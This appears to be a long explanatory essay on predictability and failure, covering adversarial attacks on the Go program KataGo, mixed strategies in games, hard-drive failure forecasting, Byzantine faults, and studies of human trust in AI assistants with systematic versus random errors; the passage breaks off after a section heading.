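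The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a different trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

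The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A single rating for each player, as used in chess and Go, would therefore badly mispredict at least one of these results.

When KataGo is losing to the trick, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. A spectator who knows the trick could predict the result much earlier.

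People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, despite years of public use. A record of ordinary games can hide it. Suppose that KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against people who know the trick. If one opponent in 10,000 knows it, KataGo's overall success rate is 99.89%, almost the same as if nobody did. But an opponent who has learned the trick can use it in every game, and KataGo would then win only 3% of its games against her.

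*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, cites such defeats as a reason to deny that these programs are superhuman. The dispute is partly about which opponents to count. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go. That description is useful for analysing a normal game, but it would badly mislead someone about to bet on KataGo against Pelrine.

### Attempts at a defence

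In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the trick.

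*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own training of the program on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

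| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other three adversaries used variants of the ring. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice against attacks that the copies never try.

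The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096. Training against any fixed attack took little compute and worked well. But none of the defences held once an attacker could study the defended program and train again. Someone who had followed these attempts could have predicted that the next version would also lose, probably to some kind of ring, but not which shape would work.

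*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports similar results for programs that learned poker and other games by self-play and then had some of their legal actions removed. In a small version of a simplified poker game, removing actions chosen by an adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as removing actions at random. In a version with about a hundred times as many states, it did 4.8 times as much. Tests that only removed actions at random would have badly underestimated the damage an adversary could do.

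KataGo remains a standard tool for studying Go. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026) relies on KataGo's estimates of who will control each part of the board. Relying on these estimates is reasonable for games between people trying to beat each other rather than to fool KataGo.

### When someone else is predicting you

A perfect Go player could publish its reply to every possible position without doing any worse, because knowing a perfect move in advance wouldn't help an opponent refute it. KataGo's predictability is a weakness only because some of its predictable moves are bad. In some other games, an opponent can exploit any predictable choice.

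In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins a euro from Ben if the coins match and loses a euro to him otherwise. Suppose Ben shows heads with probability *q* and Ann knows *q*. She does best to show heads if *q* is above one half and tails if it is below, which earns her |2*q* − 1| euros per round on average. If Ben shows heads 70% of the time, he loses an average of 40 cents a round, and he can avoid an average loss only by showing heads exactly half the time.

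In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. The best probabilities depend on the stakes. If Ann wins two euros when both coins show heads, and the other payments stay the same, Ben should show heads only 40% of the time. Ann then earns an average of 2(0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2 euros by showing heads and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 euros by showing tails, so she gains nothing by knowing his probabilities. Ben still loses an average of 0.2 euros a round, but he would lose more with any other probabilities against an opponent who knew them.

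Ben can therefore let Ann know how often he shows heads, but not when. If he alternated heads and tails in the original game, the rate would be right, but Ann would win every round once she noticed the pattern. Similarly, ticket inspectors can announce that they check one tram in ten, as long as they don't announce which.

### Does it pay to be unreliable?

In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) ask whether erratic behaviour can be an advantage even in games where people could gain by cooperating. One example is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each can shovel or wait. In their version, both get 1 if both shovel and 0 if both wait. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. Each driver would rather wait if the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

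The players repeat the game many times. At each step the model picks one of them at random, who compares the current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other action would bring if the partner did the same as before. The player switches with probability

φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

β measures the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player picks either action with equal probability, and at very high β the player nearly always picks the better one. The model's equations give the following average payoffs for a noisy player (β = 2) and a sensitive one (β = 16).

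| Player | With a noisy partner | With a sensitive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sensitive | 0.628 | 0.727 |

When a noisy player earns 0.735, the sensitive partner earns only 0.628. A noisy player who is shovelling alone stops 45% of the time when given a chance to reconsider, even though stopping lowers the payoff from 0.1 to 0. A sensitive player in the same position stops only 17% of the time. After the noisy player stops, the sensitive partner usually starts to shovel, and the noisy player collects 1.5.

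In this example, however, a noisy player with a sensitive partner earns only about 1% more than a sensitive player would, while the partner loses about 14%.

Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve, with higher-scoring players leaving more offspring. In this snowdrift game, sensitivity settles at about 5.6. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores more whatever the other player does, sensitivity keeps rising and noise brings no lasting advantage. In some stag-hunt games, where cooperation is best for both but risky for anyone who tries it alone, the population splits into noisy and sensitive players. The researchers also found games with a finite best sensitivity under four other learning rules.

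Hilbe's university, IT:U, publicised the study in *How being a bit unreliable might be an advantage, new study*. In it, Hilbe says perfect rationality makes people "completely predictable" and so easy to exploit. He gives the example of two lecturers who share a course. One is slow to answer students, so the other, who wants them to get good service, ends up answering everything.

That explanation fits matching pennies better than it fits the model, in which players react only to what their partner is doing now and never try to predict each other. The slow lecturer doesn't need to be unpredictable either. By the model's equations, a driver who always waits and never shovels would earn about 1.25 per round with the sensitive partner, compared with the noisy player's 0.735, even though everyone could predict what he would do. The study doesn't consider such a player, since its players differ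 only in their sensitivity to payoffs.

The results come from equations and simulations, not from observations of people. The model also pairs players at random, so they can't avoid a partner who leaves the work to others, whereas a lecturer who has answered every email for a term can ask for a different co-teacher next time.

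## Hard drives: a known failure rate and an unknown failing drive

A company that owns thousands of hard drives can forecast fairly well how many will fail next year, but it can rarely say which. Similarly, a player of matching pennies can announce how often he will show heads as long as he hides each choice, though nobody is hiding which drives will fail.

Backblaze, which sells online storage, has published a daily record of its drives since 2013. Their annualised failure rate was 1.57% in 2024 (Backblaze, 2025) and 1.36% in 2025, across 344,196 drives (Backblaze, 2026). The annualised rate is the number of failures divided by the number of drive-years, where two drives that each run for six months make up one drive-year. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) covers 354,415 drives.

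### Hazard and the bathtub curve

The hazard is the rate at which drives of a given age fail, among those that have lasted that long. In the simplest model it is a constant, λ. The chance that a drive is still working after time *t* is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the chance that it fails within a period τ is 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.014 per year, this is 1.39% for one year and 6.8% for five.

If the hazard is constant, a drive's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. Given that it has lasted *s* years, the chance that it lasts another *t* is e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt), which doesn't depend on *s*. A four-year-old drive is as likely to fail next month as a new one. Some researchers make the same assumption about AI agents working through long tasks. The average life in this model is 1/λ, or about 71 years. That isn't a realistic expectation for a drive, because the hazard doesn't stay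 at 1.4% for decades.

Engineers often draw the hazard as a bathtub curve instead. It starts high because some drives leave the factory with defects, then falls to a low, flat stretch and rises again as the drives wear out. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) fitted such curves to the records of 504,624 drives, of which 31,881 failed. The early risk exceeded the risk from wear for only about the first four and a half months. For an average type of drive, the hazard was 1.04% a year at age one, 2.11% at five and 3.11% at ten.

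The bathtub shape alone doesn't give good forecasts. A bathtub curve with fixed constants, common in storage simulations, predicted 2.4 times as many failures as Backblaze had and did worse than a constant failure rate.

The early fall in the curve can happen even if no single drive gets safer. Suppose that 10% of drives have a constant hazard of 20% a year and the rest have a constant hazard of 1%. The fleet starts with a hazard of 2.9%. After five years, most of the bad drives have failed and left the fleet, so its hazard is down to 1.8%.

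### Forecasting the total

Suppose a company has 10,000 drives, each with a 1.4% chance of failing next year, independently of the others. It should expect 140 failures, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.014 × 0.986) ≈ 12

In about 95% of years, the number of failures will be between 117 and 163. The forecast becomes proportionally more precise as the fleet grows. The standard deviation is 84% of the expected number of failures for 100 drives, 8% for 10,000 and less than 1% for a million.

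None of this helps identify the 140 drives that will fail. If the drives look alike, a technician who picks 140 of them will, on average, include two that will fail.

The figure of 12 also assumes that the company knows the true rate and that drives fail independently, and neither assumption is quite right. Amer and Long tested forecasting each year's failures from the previous year's rate. Over nine test periods, from 2018 to the first half of 2026, the predicted total was within about 1% of the actual total. But the forecast was 67% of the actual number in 2019 and twice the actual number in 2020. A company that expected 140 failures would have had about 209 in a year like 2019 and 70 in a year like 2020, each about six standard deviations from the forecast.

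Backblaze's quarterly failure rates also vary more than chance would explain. Backblaze reported a rate of 1.55% for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.13% for the fourth. In a fleet of more than 300,000 drives, chance alone would typically change the rate by about 0.06 percentage points between quarters.

One reason is that drives of the same type tend to have high-failure and low-failure years together. For well-observed types, Amer and Long calculated ranges that should have contained 95% of the yearly failure counts. The ranges contained only 44% when the model left out this shared yearly variation, and 92% when it included it. Types also differ greatly. Among those with at least 500 drive-years of use, the worst had about 95 times the hazard of the best.

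The failure rate of a drive type is unknown until the type has a track record. One model Amer and Long tried gave each type its own wear-out curve. It predicted 4.47 million failures for 2019 in a fleet that began the year with about 105,000 drives and actually had 2,048 failures. Nearly all the excess came from one type that had entered service the year before and had only eight failures to fit the curve to.

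### Warning signs in individual drives

Hard drives keep counts of their own errors in a format called SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology). *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, 2007) reported how well these counts predicted failure in more than 100,000 drives at Google. Google's software collected the counts from December 2005 to August 2006.

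A drive counted as failed if technicians replaced it during a repair. The technicians didn't use the SMART counts to decide which drives to replace, so the counts couldn't have caused the failures they seemed to predict.

Four counts were especially informative. The last column compares drives that had just recorded their first such event with drives that had recorded none.

| Event | Share of drives affected | Chance of failure within 60 days |
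|---|---|---|
| A background scan finds an error | under 2% | 39 times as high |
| The drive moves data off a bad sector found in a background scan | about 4% | over 21 times as high |
| The drive puts a suspect sector on probation | about 2% | 16 times as high |
| The drive moves data off any bad sector | about 9% | over 14 times as high |

Even so, more than 70% of drives were still working eight months after their first scan error. Over 56% of the drives that failed had a zero on all four counts, so a model that used only these counts would miss more than half of all failures. When Pinheiro and colleagues added every other SMART measure except temperature, over 36% of failed drives still had zero counts on every measure. The added measures included seek errors, which were of little use as a warning because more than 72% of all drives had them. Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that SMART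 data are more useful for predicting trends in large populations than failures of individual drives.

The Backblaze records look more encouraging, but they don't show that the warnings have improved since 2007. Amer and Long call a drive "warned" once any of five SMART counts rises above zero. Warned drives failed at a rate of 16.3% a year and the others at 0.40%, and only 23.8% of failures came without a warning. However, Backblaze uses the same five counts to judge its drives, and it records a failure when it removes a drive that it expects to fail soon. Some warned drives were therefore recorded as failures because Backblaze acted on the warning.

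Many warnings also come too late for a yearly plan. Only 39% of failures were on drives that already had a warning on 1 January of the year they failed.

### Better at picking drives, worse at the total

Later researchers have applied machine learning to the same counts. Amer and Long compared how well several methods predicted which of the drives in service each 1 January from 2018 to 2025 would fail within the year. The most elaborate method used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A discrimination of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

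| Basis of the forecast | Predicted failures as a multiple of actual | Discrimination | Share of failures among the riskiest tenth of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's overall rate | 1.03 | 0.500 | 10% |
| Type and age of drive | 1.05 | 0.643 | 19% |
| Type, age and any SMART warning | 1.03 | 0.735 | 44% |
| Boosted trees with monthly SMART records | 1.19 | 0.744 | 47% |

The overall rate predicts the total number of failures over the eight years well, but it can't show which drives are more likely to fail. The boosted trees are the best method for identifying those drives, though their predicted total is the least accurate. A manager could reasonably use the trees to decide which drives to inspect and a simpler method to decide how many to order. When the trees predicted only 90 days ahead, the tenth of drives they ranked riskiest accounted for 64% of the failures, but the predicted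 total was 22% too high.

Most of the uncertainty about individual drives remains even with the boosted trees' predictions. About 1.4% of the drives failed within a year, so a forecaster who always stated that rate would have a Brier score of about 0.0136. The boosted trees lowered this by about 0.0012, a skill of roughly 0.09. The small assessor that predicted GPT-3's success on data-formatting tasks had a skill of about 0.42.

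*Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) estimates how many days a drive has left, using Backblaze data only from drives that eventually failed. A program tested this way may help time the replacement of a drive known to be failing, but the test can't show how often the program would raise the alarm about a drive that never failed.

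### Why most alarms are false

In the fleet of 10,000, about 12 drives fail in an average month. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of the drives that will fail within the month and for 1% of the others. It will flag about 11 failing drives and 100 healthy ones, so only about one alarm in ten is right. Most of the alarms are false because there are more than 800 healthy drives for every failing one.

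For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Making the alarm less sensitive can usually lower the rate that far, but the alarm then misses more failures. The best earlier predictors that Pinheiro and colleagues reviewed caught at most 30% of failures and raised false alarms on about 0.2% of healthy drives. If 140 drives in 10,000 fail, such a predictor would catch 42, miss 98 and raise about 20 false alarms.

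SMART warnings produce false alarms on a larger scale. The eight January groups that Amer and Long studied included 103,347 warned drives, counting a drive again for each year it was in service. Of these, 8,661 failed within the year, or about one in twelve. A company that replaced every warned drive each January would replace twelve for each failure it avoided, and would still have 58% of the failures. This pays only if a failure in service costs at least twelve times as much as an early replacement.

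A fresh warning doesn't change this much. The failure rate is highest in the first 30 days after a drive's first warning, at an annualized 86%, but that is only about a 7% chance of failing in those 30 days.

### Drives that stop and drives that give wrong answers

If a drive stops, the computer gets no reply and can read the file from another copy. But sometimes a drive keeps running and returns the wrong data. Computer scientists call a fault "Byzantine" if the faulty component can do anything, including give different answers to different parts of the system. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the name in 1982, with a story about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A fault can be Byzantine without malice, since a loose connection can also produce contradictory messages.

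How many copies does a system need to survive *f* faulty ones, if at most *f* are faulty at once and all working copies would give the same, correct answer?

| Setting | Faulty copies stop | Faulty copies may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| One reliable reader, who hears from every working copy in time | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Copies that must agree among themselves, with messages that may be late for a while | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

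To survive two faults, a system therefore needs between three and seven copies, depending on the setting and the kind of fault.

In the first row, the reader needs only one working copy if faulty copies stop. If faulty copies can give wrong answers, all *f* of them might give the same one, so the reader needs *f* + 1 correct copies to outvote them.

The second row has no reliable reader to count the votes. With *n* copies, a group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the *f* faulty copies may never reply. Any two groups of *n* − *f* have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If faulty copies only stop, one common member is enough to keep the groups from making different decisions, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. If faulty copies can do anything, the common members must include a working one even when *f* of them are faulty, so *n* − 2*f* must be more than *f*, and *n* must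 be at least 3*f* + 1.

A system needs fewer copies to guard against predictable failures because, when a copy stops, the system can tell which one to ignore. With Byzantine faults, it needs extra copies to work out which one is wrong.

Making the failure recognisable often takes fewer resources than keeping extra copies. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If the system stores the checksum elsewhere and recalculates it each time it reads the file, accidental damage almost always shows up as a mismatch. The system can then treat the damaged copy as if it had stopped, and *f* + 1 copies are enough again. This doesn't work against someone who can alter both the file and the checksum.

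The failure rate helps to choose *f*. Suppose that a company keeps each file on two drives and replaces a failed drive within a day. At 1.4% a year, the chance that the second drive fails on that day is about 0.004%, so the chance of losing both in a year is

2 × 0.014 × 0.014/365 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. If the drives were of a type that fails seven times as often, the risk would be 49 times as high, since the rate enters twice. And if both drives sit in the same cabinet, one power surge could destroy them together, however low the rate is.

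### Spares, insurance and early replacement

A company that knows its drives' failure rate can keep enough spares and set aside money for repairs without knowing which drives will fail. If each failure costs €400, a 1.4% annual rate works out to an average of €5.60 per drive per year, and an insurer could offer cover for somewhat more than that. The insurer would need the extra for bad years, because failures with a shared cause don't average out across a large fleet.

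Replacing a drive just before it fails requires knowing when it will fail. If the hazard is constant, replacing drives at a fixed age achieves nothing, because a new drive is as likely to fail as the one it replaces. If the hazard rises with age, such replacement helps a little. On Amer and Long's figures, replacing 10,000 five-year-old drives with drives that fail at the rate of one-year-old drives would prevent about 107 failures a year. That is about 93 replacements for each failure avoided that year, even ignoring the early failures of new drives. Replacing only drives that have given a warning takes about twelve replacements per failure avoided.

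Someone with a single drive at home can't rely on an average, because her drive will either fail this year or not, and it may fail without warning. But if she keeps a second copy of her files somewhere else, she doesn't need to know when the drive will fail.

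## Aiming assistants with equal accuracy and different errors

In *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who work with automatic aiming assistants can correct for consistent errors but not for scattered ones, even when the assistants are equally accurate. Similarly, the owner of a rifle that always shoots a little to the left can aim a little to the right, but she can't correct for one that scatters its shots in every direction.

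### The missile game

Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fall towards cities at the bottom of the screen. The player destroys a missile by firing a projectile that explodes near it. An assistant moved the crosshair, but the player could take over at any time, and only the player could fire.

For each player, two of the assistants missed in a constant direction, such as above and to the right of the target, with some random scatter. The direction differed between players. Two other assistants had only random scatter. Each kind came in a low-scatter version, which hit about 70% of the missiles when the researchers ran it without a player, and a high-scatter version, which hit about 30%. A fifth assistant aimed perfectly.

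Each person played alone first, then with each of the five assistants in varying order. A session had three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty. After each round with an assistant, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, and after each session they rated their workload. In the table, recall is the share of missiles destroyed, and control time is how long the player spent moving the crosshair in each round.

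| Assistant | Trust | Recall | Control time (seconds) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.64 | 25.1 | – |
| Constant direction, low scatter | 7.82 | 0.82 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Random, low scatter | 6.28 | 0.72 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Constant direction, high scatter | 2.16 | 0.60 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Random, high scatter | 2.17 | 0.58 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

With low scatter, the constant-direction assistant did better on every measure, and players took over for half as long. With high scatter, trust was equally low for both assistants. Players moved the crosshair for about as long as when playing alone, so they had probably stopped relying on the assistant for much of the aiming. The constant direction still lowered their workload slightly.

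Accuracy affected trust more than predictability did. At low scatter, trust was 1.5 points higher for the constant-direction assistant than for the random one, but trust in each kind of assistant was at least 4 points higher at low scatter than at high scatter.

### Why a constant error is easier to correct

Let *b* be the constant part of a miss and σ the typical size of the random part. The average squared miss is then

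b² + σ²

Suppose one assistant has a constant error of 30 pixels and a scatter of 40, while another has no constant error and a scatter of 50. Both have an average squared miss of 2,500, or a typical miss of 50 pixels. A player can correct for the first assistant's constant error by aiming 30 pixels to the opposite side, which reduces its typical miss to 40 pixels, but the second assistant has no constant error to correct.

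She has to learn the constant error from the misses she sees. After *n* shots, her estimate is typically off by σ/√*n*, which is 10 pixels after 16 shots. Correcting by this estimate gives an average squared miss of 1,600 + 100, or a typical miss of 41 pixels, which is nearly as good as knowing the error exactly. About 22 missiles appeared in the easiest round of the game, so a player could learn the direction within the first 90 seconds.

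The formula also suggests why a constant direction helped so little when the scatter was high. If *b* is 30 and σ is 100, aiming off reduces the typical miss only from 104 pixels to 100.

Daronnat and colleagues give a similar explanation, that players could compensate better for systematic errors. This is plausible, but their reported measurements show how long players took control, not whether they moved the crosshair against the assistant's error.

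### Weaknesses of the experiment

The study tested one game, and each player spent only four and a half minutes with each assistant. The researchers built the assistants to differ in predictability, but they didn't measure whether players noticed the difference or ask them to predict where an assistant would aim.

The assistants were equally accurate only when they played alone. When a person fired, players destroyed more missiles with the constant-direction assistant, so they may have trusted it more because they were winning. The experiment can't separate this from a preference for predictable behaviour. The evidence for equal accuracy is also indirect, since it comes from a statistical test that found no significant difference between the assistants, and such a test can miss a small one.

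According to the methods section, the low-scatter assistants hit about 30% of the missiles and the high-scatter ones about 70%, but in the results the low-scatter assistants are the accurate ones. The methods section is almost certainly wrong, because more scatter means worse aim and players did worse with the high-scatter assistants than with none. A journal version, *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), labels the assistants correctly at first and then repeats the mistake. It reports on the same 30 players, so it isn't a replication.

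### Learning when a program will be wrong

Players in the missile game could learn how their aiming assistant failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment on whether people can learn when a program fails. The experiment focused on the program's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A boundary is simple if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong on small circles". It is consistent if the program is wrong on every case that fits the rule and right on all others.

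The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the experiment. The workers saw coloured shapes on an assembly line and had to decide whether each was defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could instead press a button that found the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin has chance *p* of being right, accepting its advice is worth

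4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

on average, so a worker should accept only if *p* is above 80%. The researchers chose at random which shapes were defective, so workers could do well only by learning where Marvin failed.

One worker's version of Marvin was wrong on every small circle. The worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made few wrong decisions after about round 45. In general, workers earned more when one rule described the errors, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed either of two such rules. They earned less when the shapes had more features.

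The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In three versions, Marvin was wrong on 70%, 85% or 100% of the shapes that fitted the rule and never on the others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time in all three. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the shapes that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

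The payments may explain part of this difference. Accepting advice on a shape outside the rule was worth 4 cents in the first three versions but only 1 cent on average in the fourth, so workers had less reason to learn the rule. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

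The researchers recommend choosing programs with simple, consistent error boundaries, even if they are slightly less accurate. They also warn that updating a program to a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if the new version fails on cases where users have learned to trust the old one, as they found in earlier work.

People who know when a program fails can sometimes prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers rigged an AI to stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter.

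### Do people mind errors on easy tasks?

Today's AI systems often fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones that people find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether users find such a system unpredictable and avoid it. They gave 577 people a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Each person then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

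The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. A calculator's abilities are also very unlike a person's, but people rely on calculators because they know what to expect. The researchers therefore propose varying how easy an error pattern is to learn separately from how human it looks.

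The bids responded only weakly to the number of errors. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times her chance of success. The tool's success rate in the demonstrations fell from 90% to 50%, which would justify bidding 20 cents less, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because bidders wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

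There is still little evidence on error patterns with accuracy held fixed. *When Errors Cut Both Ways* (Su, 2026) found that trust in a program that classified restaurant reviews fell more when it made errors in both directions than in only one, but the difference was not significant. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) says that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

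### Feeling able to predict

A user may also feel that she can predict a system when she can't. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure this feeling. Users rate six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", from 1 to 7, and the score is the average rating. Two statements concern whether the user has seen enough of the system, two whether it behaves consistently, and two whether she can tell what it will do.

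The researchers first tried the questionnaire on 200 people with an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Scores differed, as they should, between versions of the program designed to be more predictable and versions designed to be less so.

Another 200 people used a real program that judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. It handled negation badly and classed "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, half wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Some used versions that added random noise to the word scores.

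Feeling able to predict the program had almost no correlation (0.05) with predicting it correctly. Noise made people's predictions worse but didn't significantly lower their questionnaire scores. Highlighting the important words in a sentence made people feel better able to predict the program than showing the same information as a bar chart, but their predictions were no better.

In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program were in fact moderately more accurate, while people who trusted it more predicted it less well. The finding about noise is less certain than the near-zero correlation, because only 25 people used each noisy version.

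Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews. Readers can judge for themselves whether "Wasn't good..." is positive, and can easily assume that the program will classify it the same way. Participants had no such judgment to rely on with the coloured shapes.

### When a systematic error does more harm

A constant error helps only people who know about it. If nobody does, it can do more harm than a random one, because random errors partly cancel out over many cases. The average of *n* estimates, each with constant error *b* and independent scatter σ, has an expected squared error of

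b² + σ²/n

One of the assistants described earlier has a constant error of 30 pixels and a random error of 40, and the other has only a random error of 50. If they were estimating a quantity instead of aiming, with errors of the same size, both would have a typical error of 50 on a single estimate. But if someone averaged 100 estimates from each, the typical error of the average would be about 30 for the first assistant and only 5 for the second.

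A constant error can also change the user's own judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, participants saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always accurate, one answered about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made random errors. The last two algorithms' errors were the same size on average.

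Participants overestimated by 0.6 points on average before using any algorithm and by 2.7 points while using the biased one. The random algorithm produced no significant shift. Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the biased algorithm's answer, so they were not simply copying it. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only the biased algorithm overestimated by 5 points on average, and their overestimates grew over time.

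People in the main experiment also thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. Unlike players in the missile game, who could see every miss, they had little chance to notice the bias, because they saw the algorithm's answer but not the correct one.

Systematic errors may also fall on the same people each time. Bansal and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that advises doctors on which patients need extra care after leaving hospital and is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure. Suppose these patients are 5% of the total. A program that is wrong at random 5% of the time would make as many errors, but it would be wrong about a young patient with low blood pressure on about one visit in twenty instead of every visit.

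The reply to this objection is that the pattern that makes a systematic error harmful also makes it easier to find and fix. A hospital that compares the program's advice with patients' outcomes can find that the errors are concentrated in one group, and then have doctors decide those cases themselves. If the errors were random, the hospital would have no such group to check. Warning users can also help. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) studied sixty teams in a simulated military task. By Daronnat and colleagues' account, telling people about an agent's errors improved their performance, though too much information could overload them.

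This reply works only if someone checks the results and can act on them. The hospital would not notice the problem from an overall accuracy of 95%, so it would have to examine the results for different groups of patients. If it never does, random errors at the same rate would be fairer, since no group would receive all the wrong advice.

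## Whether people can foresee a machine's failures: simulated landings and language models

The workers who took advice from Marvin found out after every shape whether the program had been right. People who supervise a machine often get no such feedback and have to judge whether it is about to fail from what they can see. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested how well people predict failure when a machine is landing a spacecraft.

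### Guessing how a landing will end

In the experiment, 119 university students in Zurich played a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. Each student made 30 attempts. 10.5% of the attempts succeeded, and most students never landed.

The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network, which had learned the game by trial and error, and 20 by a person. Each recording stopped between halfway and three quarters of the way through, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. The researchers gave no feedback between guesses. At the end, they picked one landing from each set at random and paid eight Swiss francs for a correct guess.

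The network and the person succeeded equally often in the recordings, but they flew differently. The person usually steadied the craft above the middle and then came down between the flags. The network tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle.

Some students knew whether the network or the person was flying, and others didn't. The table gives the share of guesses that were correct.

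| | Network's successes | Network's failures | Person's successes | Person's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator known | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Operator not known | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

The students in both groups predicted the person better than they predicted the network, and knowing who was flying made no significant difference. So the gap probably comes from how the network flew rather than from what the students believed about AI.

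The students didn't notice the gap. They estimated how many of their 20 guesses in each set were right, with a bonus for coming within one, and their estimates were about the same for the network as for the person. Students who had landed more often in the game themselves thought they had predicted better, but their predictions were no more accurate. This is weak evidence about experts, because so few of the students could land at all.

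### Worse than always guessing "success"

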